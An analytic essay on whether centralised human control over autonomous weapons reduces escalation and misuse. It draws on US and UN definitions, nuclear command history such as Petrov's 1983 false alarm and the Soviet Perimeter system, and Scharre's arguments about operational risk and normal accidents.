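# Centralised human control over autonomous weapons: how far it reduces escalation and misuse

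## Weapons with autonomous functions, and what centralised control over them means

An autonomous weapon can, once a person has activated it, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office responsible for American policy on these weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed them since the early 1980s. One of the best known is the Phalanx, a radar-guided Gatling gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles, and that an officer can switch to automatic fire. Horowitz explained that when more missiles may be coming in than the crew can handle, the operator turns on an algorithm that targets and hits them.

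Who controls the ship's gun changes over time. Long before the ship sails, engineers decide which radar tracks the software will treat as incoming missiles. A government and its naval staff decide where the ship goes and under what rules it may shoot. At sea, the captain, or an officer assigned by the captain, judges that the danger justifies automatic fire and switches it on. For the next few seconds, the software picks a track, aims the gun and fires without a person choosing the target. The officer can still stop it if there is time to notice that something is wrong. When the danger has passed, the officer switches automatic fire off, and the gun again needs a person's order to fire.

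A government that promises to keep such a weapon under human control might mean control by any of these people. Much of the disagreement about autonomous weapons comes from not specifying which one.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most discussions start from the American definition. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the deletion, but also noted that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little practical difference. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so a Phalanx on automatic is autonomous even while an officer stands ready to stop it. The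 department has a sub-category, "operator-supervised", for autonomous weapons that let a person end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The same directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific group is a discrete one, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks. A type of target, such as any tank of a given model, does not qualify.

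Horowitz described two weapons that nobody supervises after launch but that differ in what the human chose beforehand. In the first case, a pilot believes that an enemy radar stands at a certain place and launches a missile at it. The missile flies a set distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. If the radar turns out to be on the roof of a school, nobody will call the missile back. The second weapon is a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that searches an area for a target and then dives on it. It uses an image classifier trained on Russian tanks to check one object after another until it finds a match. The pilot had a particular radar in mind, while the munition's operator had only a kind of vehicle, so the missile counts as semi-autonomous and, on the directive's wording, the munition counts as autonomous. Yet the user of a semi-autonomous missile may have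 less power to stop it than a ship's officer has over an autonomous gun.

In 2026 there is still no settled definition, and people contest the American one on several grounds, including its breadth. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the United States, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch all use some variant of "select and engage without human input", which also covers ordinary equipment that has been in service for decades. Rules written for future machines would then apply to the Phalanx as well. Britain once had a much narrower definition. In 2011 it reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction", a standard no ship's gun comes close to meeting. No state is likely to build anything that meets it, according to *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article from the US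 Air Force's university that criticises the definition. The American definition also has gaps, since the directive leaves out autonomous cyber capabilities and mines, which also go off without anyone choosing the victim.

One weapon can also fall into several categories. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticises the American definitions as imprecise because a weapon's label changes with its operating mode. Its example is C-RAM, a land-based system for shooting down rockets and mortar shells. By this reasoning, the number of autonomous weapons depends on which modes weapons are operating in when they are counted.

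Diplomats have been arguing over the same ground in Geneva, where a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty of 1980. In 2025 the chair's draft covered systems that can "select and engage" a target, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from a group that monitors disarmament talks, counted the possible addition of "identify" among the most debated issues of the week. The word came back. The NDTV

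 story *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report of June 2026, gives an idea of how much can rest on a verb: the American doctrine it quotes sorts systems by whether a human or the AI "initiates" an action. In Geneva the restored verb stands in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which covers a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target". Read strictly, each added verb is one more thing a system must be able to do before the definition covers it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair also replaced "user" with "operator".

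The argument over the definition continued through the summer. In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states not to narrow it. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a paper of 31 August with the chair's further suggestions on the paragraph containing the definition. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, the chair explained near the end of the talks that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered wording based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted it. On that reading, a gun with an automatic mode falls within the definition even if its crew never use the mode. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have selected themselves and a class of objects from which the system selects,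 a distinction similar to the one in the American directive.

The international and American rules on autonomous weapons are not final. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), in November 2026 states gave the experts two years to develop an international instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The White House ordered an update of the American directive in June. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the directive over rewriting it.

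### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the human's role rather than the weapon. A human is *in the loop* if they approve each engagement, and *on the loop* if the system engages by itself while they watch and can halt it. A human who can do neither in time is *out of the loop*, even if the system has a stop button. The Phalanx crew are in the loop when they fire each burst themselves. When the system is on automatic, the officer is on the loop if there is enough time to intervene, and otherwise out of it. The pilot who has launched the radar-homing missile is out of the loop from then on, although the missile is only semi-autonomous.

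Officials use these phrases more loosely. The doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026, describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, in which a human initiates actions. According to the doctrine, practice will shift to systems in which AI initiates actions under human monitoring, and the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The officer who turns on the Phalanx is in the loop if that means initiating the action, but not if it means approving each engagement. Horowitz has a similar complaint about "fully autonomous weapons", a phrase he thinks nobody can define.

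### Command, control and centralisation

*Command* is the authority to decide what a force does, and responsibility for it. *Control* is the means by which a commander directs, checks and stops a force or weapon while it acts. On the ship, command gives the captain the right to order automatic fire and makes the captain liable if the gun hits an airliner. The captain exercises control through the radar picture, the console and the switch.

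Command of a weapon and control of it can exist separately. If a ship's console fails, the captain still commands the gun and is responsible for it, but can no longer control it. An intruder who breaks into the ship's network may control the gun without having any authority over it. Assurances that a human remains responsible therefore concern command, and don't establish whether that human can do anything once the weapon is running.

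People also run together three arrangements that all pass for control:

- a human approves each shot;
- a high headquarters holds the permission to use the weapon;
- somebody has confined the weapon in time, area and type of target.

The tank-hunting munition could have any one of the three safeguards without the other two. In the first case, a soldier in a forward platoon watches its video feed and approves every strike, but he needs nobody's permission to launch it and may send it anywhere and at anything he sees. In the second, only the general staff can release the munitions, but once released they search without boundary or time limit and attack any vehicle without human approval. In the third, the munition's software restricts it to tanks inside a marked square of ground for twenty minutes, but a company commander can launch it on her own authority and no human approves the strike.

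An army can combine these arrangements, but they fail in different ways, and having one does not mean having another. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) group the practical measures differently, into three types: limits on how the weapon operates, including its targets, area and duration; control of the surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out; and human supervision with the power to intervene. None of the three types specifies the rank of the person who gives permission. The core difficulty, in their view, is that the environment triggers the weapon, so its user does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where.

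*Centralised control* means an arrangement in which a high level of command holds both the authority to permit a weapon's use and the power to halt it. A headquarters may have the first without the second if it insists on giving permission but has no link over which to call the weapon back. Centralised control is also different from high-level approval of a weapon's design. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attack. Such a review determines whether the force may own the weapon, not who may switch it on during an operation.

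*Delegated authority* is permission given in advance, to a lower commander or to a weapon's software, to act within stated limits. The Phalanx relies on authority delegated from the naval staff to the captain, from the captain to the officer on watch, and from that officer to the software. Unlike the officers, the software cannot be held accountable for what it does. In 2019 the Geneva experts adopted the principle, which Boulanin and colleagues quote, that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". People therefore remain responsible for the shot even when the software chooses the target. Centralisation and delegation are matters of degree, since a headquarters can delegate defence against missiles and keep control of every other use.

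*Meaningful human control* is the demand, made in the treaty talks, that a human understand, direct and be able to stop a weapon's use of force. Both the phrase and its exact content are disputed. Boulanin and colleagues list rivals such as "appropriate levels of human judgement", the wording preferred in American policy, and find that all of them accept some human control over force but differ on how and when people should exercise it. The ICRC wants the Geneva text to keep its detailed measures for putting human judgement and control into practice. According to the session transcript, Turkey told the experts that such references should not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, and that a system may perform autonomous functions within limits a human has authorised beforehand. For Turkey, limits set in advance can therefore be enough, though others would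 consider the same weapon out of control once it is launched.

### Escalation and misuse

Escalation is a rise in the violence or scope of a conflict, and its kinds are usually distinguished by what people intended. *Accidental escalation* results from an act that no commander intended. For example, when two navies face each other in a strait, one navy's automatic gun might mistake a patrol aircraft for a missile and shoot it down, and the other navy might fire back. *Inadvertent escalation* happens when a commander intends an act but not the escalation it causes. A commander might send armed drones to patrol near the rival's submarine base, thinking it a routine precaution, and the rival might take the patrol for the opening of an attack and strike first. *Deliberate escalation* is intended, as when a government orders the sinking of a ship to frighten the other side into withdrawing.

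An accident does not necessarily lead to escalation, because the other side may let it pass. The directive calls such an event an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. Some weapon failures are hard to classify as accidents, because the causes the directive lists include jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a system false signals) as well as coding errors and human error. If a third party tricks the ship's gun into firing at the patrol aircraft, the shot is deliberate even though no commander aboard intended it. The navy that lost the aircraft cannot see what happened in the ship's control room, and may have to respond before it knows whether the shot was an attack, an accident or a third party's trick.

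*Misuse* is the use of a weapon without authority, against the law, or by someone who should not possess it. Examples include a sailor turning on the gun against orders, a commander sending munitions after soldiers who are surrendering, and a militia using munitions it has captured. Use ordered from the top of the chain of command is still misuse if it is unlawful. The ICRC fears that weapons which target people will spread to armed groups and criminals, and that states may use them for policing, where the law on force is much stricter than in war.

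### Four positions

Some hold that central control is enough if senior commanders can authorise and halt the use of autonomous weapons and trained people answer to them, because the risks then stay within the range that armed forces already manage. Others hold that accidents will happen under any supervision, because complex and fast-reacting systems will sometimes fail in ways that nobody foresaw or can stop. Advocates of delegation argue that a distant headquarters may be too slow or cut off, so lower commanders and software should act within limits set beforehand. The ICRC holds that national promises are not enough and that only a binding international limit on the weapons themselves will preserve human control.

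They differ first on whether a supervisor with the right to stop a weapon has time to see the error and act before the harm is done. They also differ on whether good control within each of two opposing forces prevents escalation between them, given that each side controls only its own weapons. On misuse, they disagree about whether keeping authority high in the chain of command guards against it or only determines who can commit it. All four have to account for the possibility that a state under the pressure of war will loosen the control it promised in peacetime.

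## The case that central human control keeps the risks manageable

The case for central control starts with the interests of those who would have to give it up. Armed forces want weapons that do what their users intend, because a munition that hits the wrong target is wasted and may kill friendly troops. Political leaders want to keep their freedom to choose in a crisis, so they have reason to refuse a weapon that could widen the fighting without their order. If forces need permission from headquarters to fire, headquarters can restrain them by withholding it. The person making the decision may also notice a false alarm before anyone acts on it.

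The case depends on two predictions, that states will keep people in charge because it suits them and that keeping people in charge will limit the harm. The first follows from the claims about armies and leaders, and the second from the claims about permission and human judgement. Someone can accept either prediction and doubt the other.

### Horowitz's argument

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) makes a large part of this case as it applies to AI in and around nuclear forces. He uses strategic stability as his measure, meaning that neither of two rivals feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis, so war starts only if someone chooses it.

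He begins with the reasons for worry. An algorithm that watches for missile launches would have to learn from simulated attacks, and an enemy or a third party might hack or spoof it. Drones and undersea sensors might find the mobile missiles and submarines that a state relies on for retaliation. A state might put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft, as Russia says it will do with its Poseidon torpedo. Conventional war might also become so fast that leaders, afraid of losing before they have time to think, would plan to launch on warning or give lower commanders advance permission to fire.

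Horowitz replies that many of these fears assume that armed forces will act against their own interests. He asks why a military would want fully automated early warning when it would raise the risk of an accident. Modern forces test their equipment strictly, and doubts about whether anyone can fully validate AI already slow its adoption in the American military. "Militaries want their systems to work," he writes, and a system with large safety flaws does not work well. Armed forces routinely put up with insecure computer networks, but he argues that a network with a security hole works until somebody attacks it, while an algorithm can also fail without an attack, because its training data were poor or because someone used it for the wrong task.

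He also cites official statements. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2016 the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly because it would carry nuclear as well as conventional weapons.

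The case for central human control allows that machines do some things better than people. Tired, angry or badly trained people make fatal mistakes, and Horowitz thinks algorithms could prevent some of them. Software that recognised a launch sooner would give a president more time to decide how to respond. Central human control can therefore coexist with a good deal of automation, provided that the automation only informs human decisions.

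The argument depends on how confident a state is in its *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is, the less likely it is to integrate AI in dangerous ways. A government that expects enough of its missiles to survive loses little by waiting to check an alarm. Automation would save it minutes it does not need, but create a new way to start a war by accident. A government may accept that risk if it expects to lose its missiles or its leaders in the opening strike, because it needs those minutes to respond.

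Horowitz thinks this may be one reason why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in the core of the nuclear system. Russia considers itself weaker in conventional forces and may have to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war, which would explain its interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers. He expects North Korea, or even Pakistan, to find automation relatively tempting. He also doubts that AI will soon destroy other states' confidence that their nuclear forces would survive an attack. To eliminate a force of mobile missiles, an attacker would have to track all of them at once across a large country, pass their positions to the weapons and hit them before they moved. At sea, small underwater drones lack the power and communications to follow submarines reliably.

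Beliefs about the technology also matter, and they change over time. In Horowitz's model, people first expect too much of a new technology and check it too little. After some disappointments they trust it less than they should, as leading Union generals in the American Civil War distrusted repeating rifles that were ready for use. With experience, their trust comes to match the technology's performance. The early period is the most dangerous, because a military might delegate early warning to an unproven algorithm. The middle period is also risky, since a force that distrusts a good algorithm may miss a chance to detect a false alarm. The model is notional, and Horowitz says that the evidence so far hardly supports even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability.

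Horowitz's discussion of dictatorships makes it hard to use his argument to defend centralisation as such. An autocrat who distrusts the army has a motive to replace soldiers with machines that a few loyal people can run from a central post. The same autocrat may fear that officers in the nuclear forces will disobey an order to launch, and Horowitz notes that having fewer people between the ruler and the weapon centralises authority further. Such a ruler could have tighter central control than any democracy and no officer left to question an alarm. Horowitz's reasons support keeping human judgement in the system, but they support keeping authority high in the chain of command only where the people at the top want that judgement there.

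### Do leaders always want their hands free?

Leaders sometimes gain from limiting their own choices. In the theory of brinkmanship, which the economist Thomas Schelling developed in the 1960s, a state gets its way by raising the risk of a disaster that neither side wants. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. The threat is easier to believe if a machine will carry it out regardless.

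*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested responses to nuclear threats among British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and one of several randomly assigned Russian threats meant to keep NATO from helping. They found explicit nuclear threats more credible than vague ones and were more willing to give in to them. All three studies also produced at least some evidence that a threat backed by an automated launch system was more credible or more effective than an explicit threat that humans would carry out, although the results were not consistent. Members of the public, but not the politicians, thought the automated system was more likely to cause accidental nuclear use.

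The experiments weaken the premise that leaders will always keep their options open, but a real government would find it harder to make an automated threat credible than a survey suggests. The scenario told participants about the automated system, whereas a rival government would want proof. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, point out that automation resides in software, whose effects are difficult to demonstrate before a war. They compare the result to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window can no longer swerve, but the other driver doesn't know that. Schwartz and Horowitz also found a drawback in the target country, where automated threats made the public more willing to spend on defence than vague threats did. A leader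 who mainly wants to avoid war therefore has good reason to keep control, while one who is trying to make a rival back down has a reason to give some of it away, or to pretend to.

### Always and never

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of central control over weapons that are too dangerous to lose control of. Feaver (2017) called the central problem the *always/never dilemma* in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to a US Senate committee. The weapons must always be available when the legitimate authority orders their use, even after a devastating attack, because an enemy who thinks a clever first strike could paralyse them has a powerful incentive to strike early. Yet they must never go off by accident or without authority, because a single detonation could start an escalation that ends in catastrophe.

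Several safeguards serve the "never" side. Sensors inside an American warhead block detonation unless they detect the exact sequence of physical effects, such as spin and changes in altitude, that goes with its intended use, so dropping the warhead will not set it off. Launch crews authenticate an order before they obey it. During the later Cold War the United States also fitted weapons near potential battlefields with *permissive action links*, locks that keep a weapon inert until somebody enters the right code. Two-person rules require two authorised people to act together at any step where one individual could misuse a weapon, so one disloyal or disturbed officer cannot do it alone.

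Coded locks come closest to the centralised control that governments now promise over autonomous weapons. A regulation that forbids a battery commander to fire without permission works only if the commander obeys it. With a coded lock, neither the commander nor a soldier who steals the weapon can fire it unless headquarters releases the code. A two-person rule does not require a distant headquarters, but it fails if both officers agree to break it.

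The Soviet Union reached a similar result by other means. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that a separate organisation kept the early warheads in storage and would have released them to the forces only on orders from above. Coded locks came much later. When Soviet designers built a command system for missiles kept ready in silos, they required that an unauthorised launch be about as probable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

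Every such measure makes a weapon less certain to work when ordered. If the code for a lock does not arrive, the weapon cannot be used. Granting permission in advance solves that problem, but Feaver warned that someone might then use a weapon without authority or in the confusion of battle. Arceneaux, in an essay on nuclear command published by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, argues that delegating the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis endangers stability. Horowitz and colleagues cite the political scientist Scott Sagan's judgement that an organisation cannot fully ensure both that weapons always work when ordered and that they are never used by accident or without authority.

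Feaver also told the senators that technology matters less than the rules for using it, and that the rules matter less than the people. He described a "paradox of control", in which a headquarters imposes restrictions so tight that subordinates can't do their jobs without finding ways round them. The headquarters may not know this is happening, so a force can look more centralised on paper than it is. Feaver still favoured human judgement. He said that governments could for decades have built a system that launched with no human involvement, but that every generation of strategic leaders understood this would be extremely foolhardy. He thought the best reforms would give the president and advisers more time to decide. He noted that the United States had avoided a truly catastrophic nuclear accident, but with far too many close calls.

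### The false alarm of September 1983

The close call that people cite most often in favour of human control happened on the night of 26 September 1983, at the Soviet command centre for early-warning satellites. A computer there reported the launch of an American missile and, a few minutes later, several more. Horowitz and colleagues count five in total and describe a siren and a large red screen that flashed "launch". The warning carried the system's highest confidence rating.

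The officer on duty was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellites' visual images did not confirm a launch. Petrov doubted that the United States would launch a surprise attack, especially with only a handful of missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened. He later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. He reported a false alarm, and he was right. An official commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

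Podvig considers it extremely unlikely that nuclear war would have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine, though Horowitz writes that it easily could have. The alarm had apparently gone up the chain automatically, so other people saw it too. Podvig finds no evidence that any of the command centres above Petrov, those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, was ready to accept the alarm as real. Even if all three had accepted it, the next step would have been a conference call that probably had to include the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could have issued a "preliminary command", which only made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

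Podvig's account is more convincing because it explains what would have had to happen next, though he warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary and rests mostly on memoirs and interviews. In his account, Petrov matters less and central control matters more, because several levels of command would have had to make the same mistake. The Soviet system could include those levels because its planners had decided to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Horowitz's condition about second-strike confidence therefore explains fairly well why people had time to think during the 1983 false alarm.

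Other incidents in Podvig's survey also show human checks working, but are less reassuring. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. All but one recognised the mistake, and one division put its unit on alert. In January 1978 a radar commander who was showing his station to a senior party official ran the computer in training mode without telling his superiors. This triggered a false alarm at the General Staff of a missile attack from China, which the early-warning army cancelled about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

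Petrov's scepticism may be hard to reproduce. According to Podvig, the poor reliability of Soviet warning systems helped reduce the danger because operators expected malfunctions. A more reliable system would give fewer false alarms, but its operators might also be less inclined to doubt it, a tendency that researchers have studied in experiments as automation bias. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the display matters too. Petrov's screen reported a launch, although the satellite had measured only a flash. A screen that reported a flash would have left the interpretation to him.

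Leaders also depend on the information that reaches them. In the same years the KGB ran a computer program, VRYAN, that was meant to alert Soviet leaders when the United States was close to decisive superiority and a pre-emptive strike had become necessary. Intelligence officers tended to supply data that matched their leaders' fears. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the program then reinforced those fears. The decision still rested with the top leaders, but they were less likely to recognise a false picture because their own expectations had helped to produce it.

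### Perimeter and the fear of losing command

Confidence that missiles will survive is of little use to a government that expects to be dead before it can order their launch. The Soviet Union's answer to that fear was Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand. Horowitz and colleagues reconstruct it from interviews with former Soviet officers and from later reporting:

1. In a crisis, someone in authority would switch the system on.
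2. Sensors for light, radiation, pressure and ground tremors would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system would check for communications with the General Staff.
4. If no order to halt came within a set period, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, authority to launch would pass to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. Those officers would fire rockets that flew over the country and transmitted launch codes to the missile silos.

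In this version a person makes the final decision, though someone very junior by nuclear standards. Others have described something closer to a doomsday machine. In the newspaper article *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993), a specialist in nuclear command, wrote that the system allowed thousands of warheads to launch automatically if the top commanders were dead or out of action. He identified a Soviet test on 13 November 1984, in which two missiles flew 40 minutes apart, as an exercise of this system. A report for RAND, an American research institute, treats the Dead Hand as an automated system that permits a launch without oversight from national leaders, and models a false reading by the system as one of three paths to an unintended nuclear war. Some former Soviet officials said that the dead-hand system never entered service, though it isn't clear whether they meant all of Perimeter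 or only a fully automatic form.

Podvig uses the name Perimeter for the communication rockets and describes the rest as a procedure. A preliminary command from the leadership would authorise a reserve command post to order a launch, but only if the post had confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of both the leaders and the General Staff's central command post. Nobody outside knows how much freedom the post's operators would have had. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would have activated in a period of threat and announced to the enemy. According to Podvig, the idea lacked support among the leadership and the system never operated that way. His account is stronger on this point because it uses Soviet documents, although the secrecy around the system leaves room for doubt.

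Both sides of the argument about central control can cite Perimeter. If Podvig is right, Soviet leaders considered complete automation and rejected it, much as Horowitz would expect. But even in the milder accounts of the system, the highly centralised Soviet state feared a strike on its leadership and so arranged in advance for its most important decision to pass to a few officers in a bunker under certain conditions. Sensors would help to establish whether those conditions had been met. The state did this even though it was quite confident that many of its missiles would survive. To be confident that it can retaliate, a state must expect the people who give the order and the communication links that carry it to survive, as well as the weapons.

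The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about the system, which makes little sense if the aim was to frighten an attacker. Former officers explained that the aim was to calm Soviet leaders, who would have less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning if they knew that retaliation would follow in any case. A former colonel quoted in Engadget's *Hitting the Books* praised the system for relieving politicians and the military of "unique responsibility". Automating the last steps of retaliation was supposed to protect the leaders' deliberation, but it would also have added a new danger. If the system produced a false reading after the leaders lost contact, the decision could have fallen to officers who had no way of checking it with anyone.

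### What leaders have promised

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz treats the agreement as evidence that even rivals share an interest in avoiding a war neither intends. Britain and France have also said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. Horowitz does not list Russia among the states that have made such a statement.

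His theory predicts some of this pattern, since he expects states that doubt their second strike to be less willing to give up automatic triggers. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues reported that Chinese officials worried more about a sudden attack that their warning systems would miss than about a false alarm. A government with those fears had something to lose by promising human control, so China's agreement is better evidence of restraint than a similar promise from a state that felt secure. The agreement is still a political statement, though, and it covers only nuclear weapons, not drones, missiles and ships' guns with conventional warheads.

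### From missiles to drones

Central control depends more on how many decisions leaders must make about using their weapons than on how many weapons they have. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads at its peak. Its leaders could still control them centrally because they expected to make very few decisions about using them, and one order could release a large part of the force. An army with a few thousand armed drones of the kind called loitering munitions may have to make a separate decision for every target.

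Suppose a headquarters wants to approve each strike, a thousand munitions each find one possible target in an hour, and an officer needs a minute to examine each target. The headquarters would need about seventeen officers working without a pause. It could add staff to handle that volume, but more staff would not help if a vehicle stays in view for only ten seconds, or if a missile will hit a ship before an officer can finish examining it on the screen. The Soviet General Staff could wait for the first explosions because its missiles would still be useful afterwards, but a ship's crew under missile attack cannot wait.

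The incentive to build reliable weapons is also weaker for conventional systems. Horowitz says that trust matters far more for systems that can launch nuclear weapons than for conventional ones. An army might accept a munition that picks the wrong target once in a thousand attacks. In a war with five thousand attacks, it should expect about five such mistakes, and one could hit the forces of a country that is not yet fighting. No nuclear commander could accept that rate. Caution that comes from the horror of nuclear war will not automatically extend to a cheap weapon whose individual failures an army can absorb.

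Restrictions also disrupt a force more when it fights every day. A coded lock would delay a drone unit's ordinary work many times a day, whereas on a nuclear warhead it delays an act that almost never happens. Feaver's paradox of control suggests that the drone unit would look for ways around the lock.

Central control transfers best to decisions made before the shooting starts. A general staff may have hours to decide whether to release a batch of munitions, where to send them and what kinds of target to allow. It could withhold the launch codes until it decides, which would also make captured munitions harder to use. Horowitz mentions a possible modern equivalent of the permissive action link, which states might share as a safety technique to build confidence, but says it remains unclear how this could work technically. Such a lock would enforce a headquarters' decision about whether to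 launch, but would not help it recall munitions already searching for targets.

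## The case that accidents remain under human supervision

A headquarters can release a munition to the right unit, for the right area and against the right kind of target, and the munition may still hit a bus, even if nobody in the chain of command disobeyed an order or was careless. People who make this argument accept Horowitz's point that armed forces want their weapons to work, but doubt that this is enough to prevent accidents. Some faults appear only in use, when a supervisor can limit the harm but not prevent it.

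Scharre (2016) worked out the argument in detail in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. He left law and ethics aside, assumed that the autonomous weapon does its job properly under most conditions, and compared it with a semi-autonomous weapon that does the same job but waits for a person to approve each target. UNIDIR (2016), the UN's disarmament research institute, raised a similar concern in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*. It warned that the debate over who is responsible for a machine's attack did not cover all the ways such weapons might fail and hurt people.

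### Prediction, correction and damage

Scharre holds that people can control an autonomous system effectively only if they can predict its behaviour and correct it. Operators must know how it will act where they plan to use it and under what conditions it will fail, so that they can keep it away from those conditions. They must also be able to notice when it does something they did not intend, and then stop or redirect it.

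Scharre uses *damage potential* to mean the harm that a system could do before anyone corrects it. This depends partly on how hazardous the task is. A weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and a weapon that attacks people endangers civilians more than one that attacks only radars. Damage potential also depends on how much time passes between failure and correction, how fast the weapon fires, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. A right to intervene does not by itself shorten the time to correction. Scharre compares it to the steering wheel in a self-driving car at highway speed, which gives an inattentive person only "the illusion of control".

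In a hypothetical case, a weapon's software starts to mistake lorries for missile launchers, and the weapon hits one every 20 seconds. Its supervisor needs 60 seconds to notice, understand what is happening and halt it, by which time it has hit three lorries. If 50 weapons run the same software in the same conditions and each takes 60 seconds to halt, they hit 150 lorries.

If a weapon with the same faulty software has to stop for approval after each shot, the operator may well approve the first wrong attack, because the screen shows a launcher. But an operator who then sees a burning lorry can refuse the next request. The fault then destroys one lorry per weapon, so 50 at most, and fewer if the first operator warns the others in time. This protection disappears if operators approve every request. People were at the controls when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly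 aircraft in 2003.

Scharre makes a similar comparison between weapons that attack radars. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a place where its operator already expects a radar. Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same seeker fault, Harpy would be more likely to come across a wrong target, although its one warhead limits it to a single attack. A hypothetical drone with several missiles and no human approval could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If a person approved each target, the drone's potential damage would fall to roughly that of HARM.

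Reusable armed drones create another problem, because a force might send one on patrol during a crisis, before its government has decided to fight. By contrast, a force launches a Harpy only when it has decided to attack, because the munition doesn't come back. If a patrolling drone found an object that matched its targeting criteria, it could begin hostilities by itself. The software would have worked as designed and headquarters would have authorised the patrol, but nobody would have intended the attack.

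Software failures become harder to predict as programs grow. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lower rates would leave between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. NASA reduced the errors in the space shuttle's software to zero, but that software had only about 500,000 lines, and teams of engineers checked them by a method that Scharre considers unworkable for much larger programs. The operating environment can also cause failures. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers failed. The line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to crossing it.

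### Normal accidents

Scharre's claim that such failures are inevitable comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed his theory of *normal accidents* after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The theory concerns systems with two properties. In a system with *complex interactions*, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, a failure spreads quickly and leaves people little time to step in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, whatever its managers do. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, though they may be rare.

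The accident at Three Mile Island began with a leaky seal. Moisture reached an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps supplying cooling water to the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. As the reactor overheated, control rods dropped in and stopped the chain reaction, though the core still gave off heat. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam. It then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, who had some 2,000 alarms in their control room, found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost about a billion dollars.

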